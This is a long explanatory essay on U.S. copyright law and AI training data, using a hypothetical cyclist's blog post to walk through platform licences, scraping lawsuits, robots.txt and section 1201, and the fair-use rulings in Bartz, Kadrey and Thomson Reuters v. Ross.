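Many writers and artists object that the rule leaving style unprotected made sense when imitators were human. A person needed months or years to learn someone else's style and could then produce only so much, whereas a model trained on the mechanic's posts can write a thousand more like them in an afternoon. Readers who would once have visited the blog may no longer need to. People who commented to the Copyright Office also worried that large amounts of machine-made work would weaken the incentive for humans to create. The office acknowledged the complaint about style in its 2024 report on digital replicas but did not recommend a new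 right to protect it.

The objection is right about the stakes, but it is much less convincing as a case for owning a style. The mechanic learned that style from other writers, and a right strong enough to stop a chatbot would also let those writers stop the mechanic. The harm comes from the volume of competing text, and would be nearly as bad if the thousand posts had no particular style. The objection is therefore about the effect on the market, the fourth fair use factor. Law360's *IP Notebook* still called this theory of harm "unsettled" in September 2026.

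## Permission: platform terms, open licences and implied consent

Anyone may use the facts in the hub post, but copying its wording requires a legal exception or the mechanic's permission. Although no AI company has asked the mechanic, one may still have permission if the mechanic accepted a website's terms, put an open licence on the text, or published it in a way that a court would treat as consent.

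### What users give a platform

Most large platforms let users keep ownership of what they post and take a licence to use it. X's terms say "What's yours is yours — you own your Content", according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The licence is non-exclusive, so the user can still give the same permission to others. It is usually sublicensable, which lets the platform pass the permission on. An AI company can therefore have lawful permission to copy a post even if its author has never heard of the company.

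The clauses differ in detail:

| | X (October 2026) | Meta (January 2025) | Stack Overflow (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Expressly allowed, for generative and other models | Not mentioned, but Meta may use, copy and modify posts | Not mentioned, but the company may exploit posts commercially |
| Sharing with others | X may make posts available to other companies, without paying the user | Meta may sublicense posts, within the user's privacy settings | Anyone may reuse posts under an open licence |
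| End of the licence | None stated in the clause | When Meta's systems delete the content | None, even if the user removes the post |

X's clause is the broadest. The text in ConductAtlas' *Content License Including AI Training* covers "any purpose", and users agree that access to the service is sufficient payment. The passage that a federal court quoted from the September 2023 version did not mention AI. Fortune (2024) reported in October that X would let outside "collaborators" train AI on user data from November 15 unless users opted out, and that X had not made clear how to opt out. Reddit already licensed its data to outside companies.

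Meta's clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Royalty-Free Worldwide Content License*, gives the example of a photo that Meta may store, copy and share. The clause also lets Meta "use" the content and create derivative works from it, so a user would have a weak argument that it covers running a social network but not training a model. Meta would claim fair use in any case. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta already trained on public posts elsewhere and planned to add European users' public posts from May 2025.

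A platform gets only the permission that the person posting was able to give. Because the mechanic pasted the three paragraphs into the forum, a company that buys the forum's archive probably has permission to copy them, but it has none for the rest of the post, which appears only on the blog. If another cyclist had pasted those paragraphs, the forum would have no licence from the mechanic.

Wührl and colleagues describe publishers that license creators' work without the creators' consent, and platforms that change their terms in their own favour once users find it hard to leave. Legally, a user who clicked "I agree" consented, though few people who joined a forum in 2012 can have had AI training in mind.

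### Why a posted notice changes nothing

A contract changes when both sides agree to change it. A "Goodbye Meta AI" notice is at most a proposal, and Meta does not accept that proposal when its software displays the notice. Users also grant Meta the licence again each time they upload something, including the notice itself.

Platforms announce new terms and treat continued use as acceptance. American courts often enforce such changes if users had fair warning and could leave, but not always. X sued the data company Bright Data in 2023, then added a ban on helping others to break its terms and accused Bright Data of breaking that too. The judge refused to consider the new accusation because X had found no case in which a party could rewrite a contract in the middle of a lawsuit about it.

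Users can do more by acting within the terms. Deleting a Facebook post ends the licence once the content is gone from Meta's systems, and Meta told Axios (*Meta's AI feasts on user data*, 2024) that it would not use deleted posts in future training. Deletion does not affect models already trained. American authors can also end most licences they granted after 1977 once 35 years have passed, and no contract can remove this right. The mechanic could end the forum's licence this way from 2061.

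### Whether a platform can forbid copying

Platforms also use their terms to restrict scraping, the automated copying of data from a site, by other companies. X bans scraping without its written consent, and it sued Bright Data, which sells scraped data and scraping tools. X did not own its users' posts and so could not sue for infringement, so it sued for breach of contract and several related wrongs. Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California dismissed the whole complaint in May 2024 in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*.

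As a non-exclusive licensee, X was free to use the posts but had no right to stop anyone else from using them. Its ban on scraping would have given it that right by another route. Alsup found that this clashed with the Copyright Act in three ways:

- X could block copying that a post's author was happy to allow.
- X could block fair uses, because nobody could copy posts on a large scale without paying it.
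- X could control material that copyright leaves free, such as usernames, likes and short comments.

Under conflict preemption, state law, including contract law, gives way when it obstructs the purposes of a federal statute. Judge Alsup thought X was setting up a "private copyright system". X could have required users to give it exclusive rights, but that would have put at risk the immunity that platforms have for material their users supply.

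The more common argument is that a contract claim merely duplicates copyright. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, has often rejected that argument, and *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, praised Alsup for finding a way around those cases. The argument can succeed in New York, where the federal appeals court in 2022 threw out a contract claim by Genius, a lyrics website that accused Google of copying its transcriptions of songs Genius did not own.

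Alsup's ruling binds no other court, and it leaves platforms some protection. He suggested that a claim brought to protect users' privacy might survive, and he let X revise its claims about the burden on its servers. X returned with much more detail, alleging that scrapers made up only 3 to 5 percent of its traffic but forced it to spend over $100 million a year on extra capacity. In November 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (N.D. Cal.), Alsup allowed the claims about access to the servers but again rejected the ones about copying posts.

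X has also struggled to show harm in its suit against two nonprofits that scraped tweets to study hate speech. When X asked the Ninth Circuit to revive the case, one judge questioned its claim for contract damages, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit's case against Anthropic depends largely on the kinds of claim Alsup left open. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots scraped its forums to train Claude. It sued in a San Francisco state court, not for copyright infringement but for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (interference with its servers), interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition.

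Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court. The Copyright Act expressly displaces a state claim only if the claim concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to copyright. Thompson thought that Reddit's content probably was that kind of work. But Reddit complained about how and why Anthropic entered the site, the strain on its servers, its privacy commitments to users, and misrepresentations by Anthropic, which copyright law does not cover.

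Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, explains that the order decided only which court should hear the case. Thompson wrote in it that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but Rijo notes that such statements rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic has not yet had to answer. In late September 2026 the merits were still undecided.

Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract, so if Reddit wins, Anthropic could owe money for copying that copyright law would have excused. Alsup wanted to prevent that result, and Anthropic can still put his reasoning to the state court, though the judge there need not follow it. Anthropic could also point out that Reddit sells access to the same posts, since selling access to users' posts was Alsup's main complaint about X. Reddit's best reply is probably the privacy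 promises it made to its users.

The users are not parties to either lawsuit. If the mechanic's forum sued a scraper and won, the forum would keep the money. The mechanic could still bring a copyright claim over the three paragraphs, unless the scraper had a licence from the forum.

### Creative Commons licences

Some writers want strangers to reuse their work. Creative Commons, an American non-profit, publishes standard licences for this purpose, and each sets between one and three of these conditions:

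- **Attribution:** credit the author, link to the licence and mention any changes. All six of the main licences require this.
- **NonCommercial:** do not use the work primarily for commercial advantage or payment.
- **ShareAlike:** publish any adapted version under the same licence.
- **NoDerivatives:** do not publish adapted versions. No licence combines this with ShareAlike, which assumes that people may adapt the work.

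Wikipedia, the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and its sister site Bicycles Stack Exchange all use the Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which allows commercial use. If the mechanic had posted the three paragraphs on Bicycles Stack Exchange, a publisher could print them in a repair manual and sell it, as long as it credited the mechanic and linked to the licence. A publisher that left out the credit would lose the licence and could be infringing copyright. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2008, in a case about model-railway software, that breaking the conditions of an open licence can be copyright infringement.

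These conditions apply only to people who need permission. The current licence provides that where an exception such as fair use applies, "You do not need to comply with its terms and conditions." For example, a critic who quotes two sentences of a Wikipedia article in a magazine does not have to release the magazine under an open licence.

If training on Stack Overflow answers is fair use, the developer does not have to credit their authors. Otherwise, the developer needs the answers' Attribution-ShareAlike licence and must meet its conditions. Crediting millions of people in a useful way would be hard, although the licence accepts any reasonable method. ShareAlike applies only if the developer shares an adapted version of the text, and whether a model or its answers count as one is unsettled. A company building a commercial product could not rely on a NonCommercial licence. Attribution-ShareAlike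 text is somewhat safer to train on than an ordinary blog post, because a developer whose fair use defence fails can still argue that it complied with the licence.

Some owners enforce open licences as contracts, which might avoid the problem of fair use. Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, sued the television maker Vizio on this theory, seeking the release of source code. *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024), on Heather Meeker's blog, suggested that Alsup's reasoning could affect such claims. Suing in contract would make little difference for Creative Commons text, because the licence itself exempts fair uses.

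A Creative Commons licence is irrevocable. The author can stop offering the work under it, but anyone who already has a copy may go on using and sharing it. Stack Overflow's users post their answers under such a licence. When the company announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or defaced their old answers in protest. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some of the users, as the site's terms allowed.

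### Implied consent

The mechanic's own blog has no platform terms and no open licence. A developer could still argue in principle that publishing on the open web implies permission to copy, since a non-exclusive licence need not be in writing. The argument relies chiefly on *Field v. Google*, a 2006 decision by a federal court in Nevada.

Blake Field, a lawyer, put 51 of his own works on a website and sued Google for offering "cached" copies, snapshots of his pages that users could open from the search results. Field knew that a short tag in each page's code would have stopped Google from offering the copies, and he deliberately left it out. The judge held that his silence amounted to a licence because he knew what Google would do and how to prevent it. Google also won on other grounds, including fair use.

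*Parker v. Google*, from the same year, is often cited alongside *Field*, but it has less to do with consent. Gordon Roy Parker sued over Google's Usenet archive, which included his posts. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the claim because Google's system archived everything automatically, and direct infringement requires a deliberate act of copying. That reasoning would hardly protect an AI developer, because people deliberately choose the sources for a training set.

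*Field* is a better precedent for developers, but its support is limited because consent to a search engine's copy is poor evidence of consent to chatbot training. Caching was a well-known practice, and so was the way to refuse it. If the mechanic wrote the hub post in 2015, nobody could have known that it would train a chatbot. The purposes also differ, since a cached page helped people see what Field had written, while a chatbot's answer may replace a visit to the blog.

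The argument for an implied licence is stronger for a post published in 2026, when AI training is common knowledge and websites can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. But in 2013 a New York judge refused to infer a licence from the Associated Press's failure to block a news-monitoring company's crawler, because the judge did not want to make copyright owners responsible for preventing copying. The early rulings on AI training have depended on fair use instead.

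A plain sentence on the blog, such as "Do not use this site to train AI", would help the mechanic in a way that the same sentence on Facebook would not. It would not override fair use, and it probably would not bind a stranger as a contract, but it would make implied consent very hard to find. The mechanic could also add the sentence later. In Parker's 2008 case against Yahoo and Microsoft, the Pennsylvania court agreed that he had implicitly licensed cached copies of his website, but it let him pursue a claim over copies shown after he sued, because an owner can withdraw an implied licence that nobody paid for. A search engine can then drop the cached page. An AI developer can leave the hub post out of its next dataset, but it has no simple way to remove what an existing model learned from it.

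## Refusal: robots.txt, opt-out signals and access barriers

A site owner who does not want a crawler to copy the site can ask the operator to stay away or can block the download. American courts have so far given such requests almost no legal force on their own, but have treated barriers as something a federal statute may protect.

Website owners usually ask crawlers to stay away from pages through robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a site. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the format in 1994, when people mostly worried about crawlers overloading small servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as a standard in 2022. The standard specifies that the rules are not a form of access authorisation.

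### Reading a robots.txt file

The mechanic's blog might have this one:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `User-agent: GPTBot` | The rule below is for GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI. |
| `User-agent: CCBot` | It is also for Common Crawl's crawler. |
| `Disallow: /` | Stay away from every page. The slash stands for the whole site. |
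| `User-agent: Google-Extended` | The next rule is about Google's use of pages for its Gemini models. This name does not belong to a separate crawler. |
| `Disallow: /` | Do not use any page for that purpose. Google Search may still list the blog. |
| `User-agent: *` | The next rule is for every crawler that the file does not name. |
| `Disallow: /drafts/` | Stay out of the drafts folder. Everything else is open. |

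The mechanic forgot to list ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, in robots.txt, so it falls under the asterisk rule and may collect the hub post. To refuse every AI company, the mechanic would have to name each of their crawlers and add new ones as they appear, or disallow all crawlers, including those of search engines.

The file also covers only the mechanic's own site. The three paragraphs on the cycling forum are under the forum's robots.txt, which the mechanic cannot edit, and the mechanic's file does not cover a copy of the guide that a stranger reposts elsewhere. Blocking GPTBot does not stop OpenAI from getting the post from someone else's archive, and a line added in 2026 does not remove a copy that a crawler saved in 2019. Some operators also exempt certain visits. Google's fetchers, for example, generally ignore robots.txt when a user has asked for the page.

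### How many sites refuse, and how many crawlers comply

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60 percent of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, up from 23 percent in September 2023. Only 9.1 percent of misinformation sites did so. A developer that obeyed every robots.txt file would therefore lose far more reputable reporting than misinformation. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, reported in July 2025 that only about 37 percent of the top 10,000 domains had a robots.txt file.

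*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of compliance. The researchers changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and monitored the logs for 40 days, tracking 130 bots that identified themselves and many anonymous ones. Bots complied less often with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. One university's logs may not represent the web, but the experiment distinguishes bots that obeyed a rule from bots that would not have visited the page anyway, which traffic counts alone cannot do.

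TollBit charges AI companies for access to publishers' sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. By its count, about 13 percent of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 percent at the end of 2024. Most requests from bots that TollBit could recognise still complied.

### Newer signals

Robots.txt was designed to control crawlers' visits, but many site owners now care more about how their text is used afterwards. In 2025 an IETF working group began drafting a standard vocabulary that would let an owner accept search indexing and refuse AI training in one machine-readable line. Before the standard was finished, Cloudflare introduced "content signals" in September 2025, which let an owner say yes or no separately to search, AI training and use as material in an AI answer.

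Really Simple Licensing (RSL), whose backers include Reddit and the publisher Ziff Davis, lets a website add a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms. The terms may require credit, a subscription, or a payment each time a crawler visits or a model uses the page. Version 1.0 came out in December 2025.

Like robots.txt, all of these depend on the operator's cooperation. RSL terms might bind a company that agrees to them, but an owner would have to persuade a court that fetching a page counts as agreeing, and then answer Judge Alsup's objection that contracts should not create a private copyright system. In the European Union a machine-readable refusal can have legal effect, and Cloudflare's wording for content signals invokes EU law.

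Cloudflare can also block AI crawlers, because its servers sit between a site and its visitors and can withhold the page. Since July 2025 it has asked new customers whether to allow AI crawlers, with blocking as the default.

### Section 1201

Congress passed section 1201 of Title 17 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), mainly with digital locks on films and music in mind. The section prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

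The scraping cases depend mostly on two definitions. A measure controls access if, in normal operation, it requires a visitor to supply some information or go through some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing or disabling the measure, without that authority.

The offence is bypassing an access barrier, whatever the copying is worth. In its suit against SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results, Google sought between $200 and $2,500 for each bypass, according to PPC Land's *Google sues scraper while being the internet's biggest scraper itself*. SerpApi handles hundreds of millions of queries a day. If only 100 million of them counted as violations, the minimum would be $20 billion.

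Appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must link the bypassing of an access barrier to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit said in 2010 that no link is necessary. Under that reading, a company could win on fair use and still owe money for bypassing a barrier to get the text.

### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and IGN, publishes most of its articles without a paywall. It alleged that GPTBot copied them even though its robots.txt files disallowed the bot, and that this was circumvention. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the circumvention claim in an *Opinion & Order* of December 15, 2025.

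Stein compared robots.txt files to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler can load a disallowed page without a password, key or special process, so its operator is only disregarding a request. For the same reason, Stein found no circumvention, which in his view requires an affirmative act to disable a measure, comparable to breaking into a computer system.

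Ziff Davis then proposed a new complaint with stronger allegations. It alleged that OpenAI had publicly encouraged site owners to use robots.txt against GPTBot, that OpenAI employees found compliance was hindering their work, and that the company then reconfigured the bot to ignore the files. It added that reputable operators build their bots to obey robots.txt by default. In a second *Opinion & Order*, three days after the dismissal, Stein refused to allow the new complaint because it would fail too, since even on those facts a robots.txt file has no effect unless the bot's builder has chosen to heed it.

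The reconfiguration supported Ziff Davis's case, since it looks like the affirmative act that had been missing. But it bears on circumvention, which Stein did not reach the second time because there must be an access control before anyone can circumvent it. If the bot's own settings counted as part of that control, an operator that never read robots.txt would be less exposed to liability than one that obeyed it for years and then stopped, which is an odd result.

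Ziff Davis relied on a 2007 Pennsylvania decision that treated a robots.txt file as an access control. In that case, the file kept people out because the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, did not show users any page that the site's file disallowed. The Pennsylvania court warned against reading its decision as a general rule.

Stein's rulings do not bind other courts, and they concern only the claim about access. OpenAI had not asked him to dismiss the main claim, that training on the articles infringed copyright.

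### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Google uses a system called SearchGuard to block automated visitors to its results pages. Reddit alleges that SerpApi sells a tool that bypasses SearchGuard, and that Perplexity, an AI answer engine, used the tool to collect snippets of Reddit posts for its answers. Reddit (2025) claimed in its original complaint that Perplexity's citations to Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

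In July 2026 another judge of Stein's court let most of the section 1201 claims proceed. The defendants had argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to text that any human can read. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge answered that a door with facial recognition controls access to a house even though it opens for the residents. Unlike a robots.txt file, SearchGuard restricts access even for visitors who don't want to comply.

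The ruling settled several other points in Reddit's favour, for now:

- **Short extracts.** The rule against copyright in short phrases covers expressions of about one to four words, so snippets of several sentences can qualify.
- **Who may sue.** Section 1201 claims are open to "any person injured", not only to copyright owners. X lacked the right to sue over its users' posts, but Reddit can sue over a barrier in front of its users' posts.
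- **Authority.** A copyright owner need not have approved the particular barrier. Broad permission to control access is enough.
- **Buying the data.** Perplexity had said that buying scraped data is no violation, in a motion that Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) describes. The judge found it plausible that Perplexity ran the queries itself.

Reddit lost its claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, which the judge thought were copyright claims under another name. It also lost a claim under a separate part of section 1201 about tools that defeat copy protection, because SearchGuard limits access but does not control copying afterwards. The judge assumed throughout that Reddit's allegations were true, and Reddit has yet to prove them.

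### Google v. SerpApi

Google has fared worse against the same defendant over the same barrier. On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California permanently dismissed its claim for results with no copyrighted content, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google's DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026). A list of links is not a work that section 1201 protects. For results that do include copyrighted material, Google had not alleged facts showing that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard, but the judge let it try again on that part.

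Google then cited agreements with Reddit and two unnamed partners, plus its own privacy policy. SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had not produced the contracts or quoted their terms. The new complaint's only examples of protected content were photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays, and SerpApi said the Ruth picture, from 1921, was already in the public domain.

The judge dismissed Google's case against SerpApi again on November 9. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule the scraping lawful. She gave Google until November 30 to supply the missing details or lose the case for good.

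The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. SerpApi acknowledged in its motion that Gonzalez Rogers had rejected its other arguments for dismissal. Reddit succeeded where Google failed largely because Reddit described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google, while Google had said little more than that it held licences.

That difference would favour the mechanic, because a blogger who turns on a blocking service owns the copyright and plainly authorises the barrier. A forum would have a harder case, because it would have to find that authority in its user agreement.

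Masnick (2026), who writes the technology blog Techdirt, sees these lawsuits as part of an effort to charge for access to the open web. His complaint is persuasive because Section 1201 is itself federal law, so Alsup's reason for rejecting X's contract claim would not apply to it. A platform might therefore use an access barrier to gain much of the control that Alsup denied X. The July ruling against Google limits this somewhat, since the statute does not cover facts, links and usernames.

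### The Canadian publishers' suit

The Canadian Press and three other Canadian news organisations, Postmedia, Torstar and The Globe and Mail, are making a similar argument against Anthropic. They say it breached their websites' terms and circumvented technological protection measures, according to Karadeglija (2026), *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario*, a report for The Canadian Press, itself a plaintiff. They filed on October 6, according to another report by Karadeglija. No court has ruled on the allegations.

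Stein's reasoning may not apply in Canada. The Canadian statute protects any effective technology that controls access to a work in the ordinary course of its operation, without the American requirement that a visitor supply information or go through a process. A Canadian judge could still decide that robots.txt is not "effective", because it does not stop a crawler that ignores it.

### Which refusals bind

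| Refusal | Position in the United States |
|---|---|
| A sentence on the page, such as "Do not use this site to train AI" | A request. |
| robots.txt, content signals and similar preferences | Requests, on Stein's reasoning. |
| RSL licence terms | An offer. They bind an operator that accepts them. |
| A system that blocks automated visitors | Probably binding under section 1201 if it guards copyrighted text with the owner's authority. |
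| A login or paywall | The strongest. Section 1201 may apply, and the account holder has usually agreed to terms as well. |

Ignoring a request not to copy probably does little to weaken a fair use defence, because the defence exists for people who copy without permission. When the rap group 2 Live Crew parodied "Oh, Pretty Woman", the song's publisher had refused them a licence. The Supreme Court said in 1994 that a refusal does not weigh against a use that is otherwise fair. In Google v. Oracle (2021), it doubted whether a copier's bad faith matters at all.

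Breaking through an access barrier is riskier than ignoring robots.txt. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks that knowingly training on pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use but not decide the question. If Stein is right, ignoring robots.txt does not by itself make access illegal, but taking text from behind a working barrier may.

A request weakens an implied-consent argument and can help show that a company knew the owner objected. Owners keep their rights without making one, so the infringement claim over the hub post would be the same if the mechanic had never written a robots.txt file. The Copyright Office concluded that requiring owners to opt out is inconsistent with the principle that copying requires consent.

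## Court rulings on training as fair use

The mechanic's objections to crawlers matter most if copying for training is not fair use, because fair use needs no permission. The main American decisions on this question come from three lawsuits. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco accepted the fair-use defence for companies that make chatbots, but one refused to extend it to a library of pirated books and the other warned that many developers would lose against better evidence. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected the defence for a legal search tool. The judges all weighed the same four factors and differed mainly over what counts as the purpose of training.

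### The older cases both sides cite

Developers usually start with *Authors Guild v. Google*, a 2015 decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books without asking the authors. Anyone could search the scans for a word and see how often each book used it, along with up to three "snippets" of about an eighth of a page each. Google permanently withheld parts of every book so that nobody could piece together a whole one through repeated searches.

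In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit held that Google's book search was fair use. Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article had brought the word "transformative" into fair use law, wrote that the search tool served a different purpose from reading because it gave people information about books. Google had to copy each book in full because a search of a partial copy could not show that a word was absent from the book. On the third factor, the amount of the work used, Leval gave more weight to how much text the public could see than to how much Google had copied. He also thought the case tested the boundaries of fair use.

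In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), four high school students sued the company that ran Turnitin, a service that checks student essays for plagiarism by comparing them with web pages, periodicals and earlier essays. Their schools required them to submit work through Turnitin, which kept a copy of each essay for later comparisons. The students had written on their essays that they did not consent to the archiving. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and several nearby states, ruled that it was fair use. Turnitin kept whole essays, but its purpose was unrelated to what they expressed, its staff did not read them, and nobody would use the archive as a substitute for an essay.

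Copyright owners prefer to cite *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a Supreme Court case about Warhol's screenprint of Prince. The foundation argued that Warhol had given Goldsmith's photograph a new meaning, but the majority held that a new meaning is not enough by itself. Both images were portraits of Prince that could illustrate a magazine story about him, and the foundation had charged for the licence. When two uses share much the same purpose and the second is commercial, the copier needs some other justification for taking that particular work. A parodist has one because a parody has to borrow from the song it mocks, but the majority found no such justification for the foundation's use.

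*Warhol* exposes a weakness in the developers' two precedents. Google could not make a novel searchable without scanning it, and Turnitin could not detect copying from an essay it did not hold. But a language model trained without the mechanic's hub post would be almost exactly as good, so the developer has hardly any reason to copy that post, even though it has a strong reason to copy a great deal of text.

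### Bartz v. Anthropic

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, who had dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, ruled on Anthropic's use of books. He considered each of the company's uses separately, which decided the case. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. Anthropic put some books from each group into training sets and kept the rest in a permanent library.

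In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative". Anthropic had not copied the books to give them to readers, and the three authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given readers copies. Alsup wrote that the models trained on the works "to turn a hard corner and create something different". He said the case would have been different if Claude's output had infringed.

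In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge Alsup found the amount of copying reasonable because training needed an enormous quantity of text. He followed Judge Leval's opinion in Authors Guild v. Google in asking how much of the text had reached the public. The second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, favoured the authors because Anthropic had wanted their books partly for the quality of the writing, but it did not outweigh the other factors.

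Scanning the purchased books was fair use on the narrower ground that each scan replaced a printed copy Anthropic had bought and destroyed, and did not add a copy to circulation.

Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic kept even the books it had decided never to train on, which made it hard to describe the library as a step in training. Alsup also doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book it could have bought or otherwise accessed lawfully, even if it trained on the file at once and then deleted it. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called the ruling "somewhat nuanced", and both sides claimed parts of it as wins. Anthropic settled the piracy claims before trial.

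### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same court, ruled for Meta in a suit brought by thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had begun licensing talks with publishers but dropped them and downloaded the books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models.

Chhabria agreed with Alsup about purpose, calling Meta's use "highly transformative". People read books for pleasure or instruction, whereas Meta copied them to build a tool that can edit an email, translate a passage or write code. He also accepted the copying of whole books, since a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one.

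The two judges disagreed about piracy. Chhabria thought a download had to be judged in light of its ultimate purpose, which here was training. Piracy could still count against a developer, for instance if its downloads had helped pirate sites survive, but the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of that. A separate claim, that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them over a file-sharing network, remained undecided.

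Downloading a novel from a pirate site and training on it was probably infringement under Alsup's reasoning and fair use under Chhabria's. Alsup's approach better fits the library, which had uses apart from training. For a file that went straight into a training run, Chhabria's approach seems closer to *Warhol*, which directs judges to the use in question. The awkward result is that a company that could have bought the book pays nothing and is no worse off legally for pirating it.

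Meta won Kadrey v. Meta after the plaintiffs presented little evidence. Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, mainly because of its effect on the market for those works, but the plaintiffs had barely argued this point. He wrote that his decision did not establish that Meta's use was lawful, and it binds only the thirteen writers who sued.

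### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence built a search engine that let lawyers ask questions in plain language and get back passages from court opinions. The search engine could draw on about ten million opinions, all free of copyright, but it had to learn which passages answer which questions. Ross hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, with each passage labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

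The memo writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, because the headnotes were "an easy way" to frame them. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross therefore got both wording from Westlaw and its editors' pairing of each legal point with the text that supports it, which was much of what the system needed to learn.

Ross's expert identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled. Judge Stephanos Bibas compared the texts himself and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them. According to FKKS's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*, he believed he could judge similarity well because he was an ordinary user of headnotes.

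In 2023, Judge Bibas largely refused to decide Thomson Reuters' case against Ross without a trial. He reversed himself in February 2025, finding that purpose and market effect favored Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and that the other two fair use factors favored Ross. *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (Englund and Marino, 2025) noted that he was the first American judge to reach a conclusion on fair use and AI training data. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described this as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

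#### Purpose

Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the three judges that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross had shown them only to a machine. The court accepted that this "intermediate step" arguably made a slight difference, but it called the use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross used the headnotes to build a tool that helps people find relevant law, which is also Westlaw's purpose in using them.

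Ross's commercial aims weakened its fair use defense. It advertised a price "in line with" Westlaw's, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched to Ross.

The court distinguished *Authors Guild v. Google* on the same ground. According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court reasoned that Google's tool could send readers to the books, whereas Ross's was meant to keep lawyers away from Westlaw. Ross also cited software cases in which courts had excused copying needed to make programs work together. The judges replied that Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

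Five months earlier, in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, the same court held that a website was probably making fair use of building standards when it republished them word for word, because lawmakers had written the standards into building codes and the site was telling people what the law is. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* points out that the ruling also depended on the standards body's failure to prove harm to its market. Ross relied on the case but lost. Together, the two decisions suggest that this court will accept even complete, commercial copying if its purpose is distinct from the original's, but will reject even a small amount of copying if the purpose is the same.

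#### Amount and source

Ross had copied a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. Judge Bibas had found that the third fair-use factor, the amount used, favored Ross because its users never saw any headnotes. Judge Leval had also measured the amount used by what the public could see. The Third Circuit asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and found that it had, because it needed none of the headnotes and each one was a complete work in itself.

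This disagreement matters a lot to anyone who writes short texts online. Under Leval's measure, a chatbot that never repeats the hub post has taken almost nothing that counts, while the Third Circuit's measure starts from the fact that the developer copied all 600 words.

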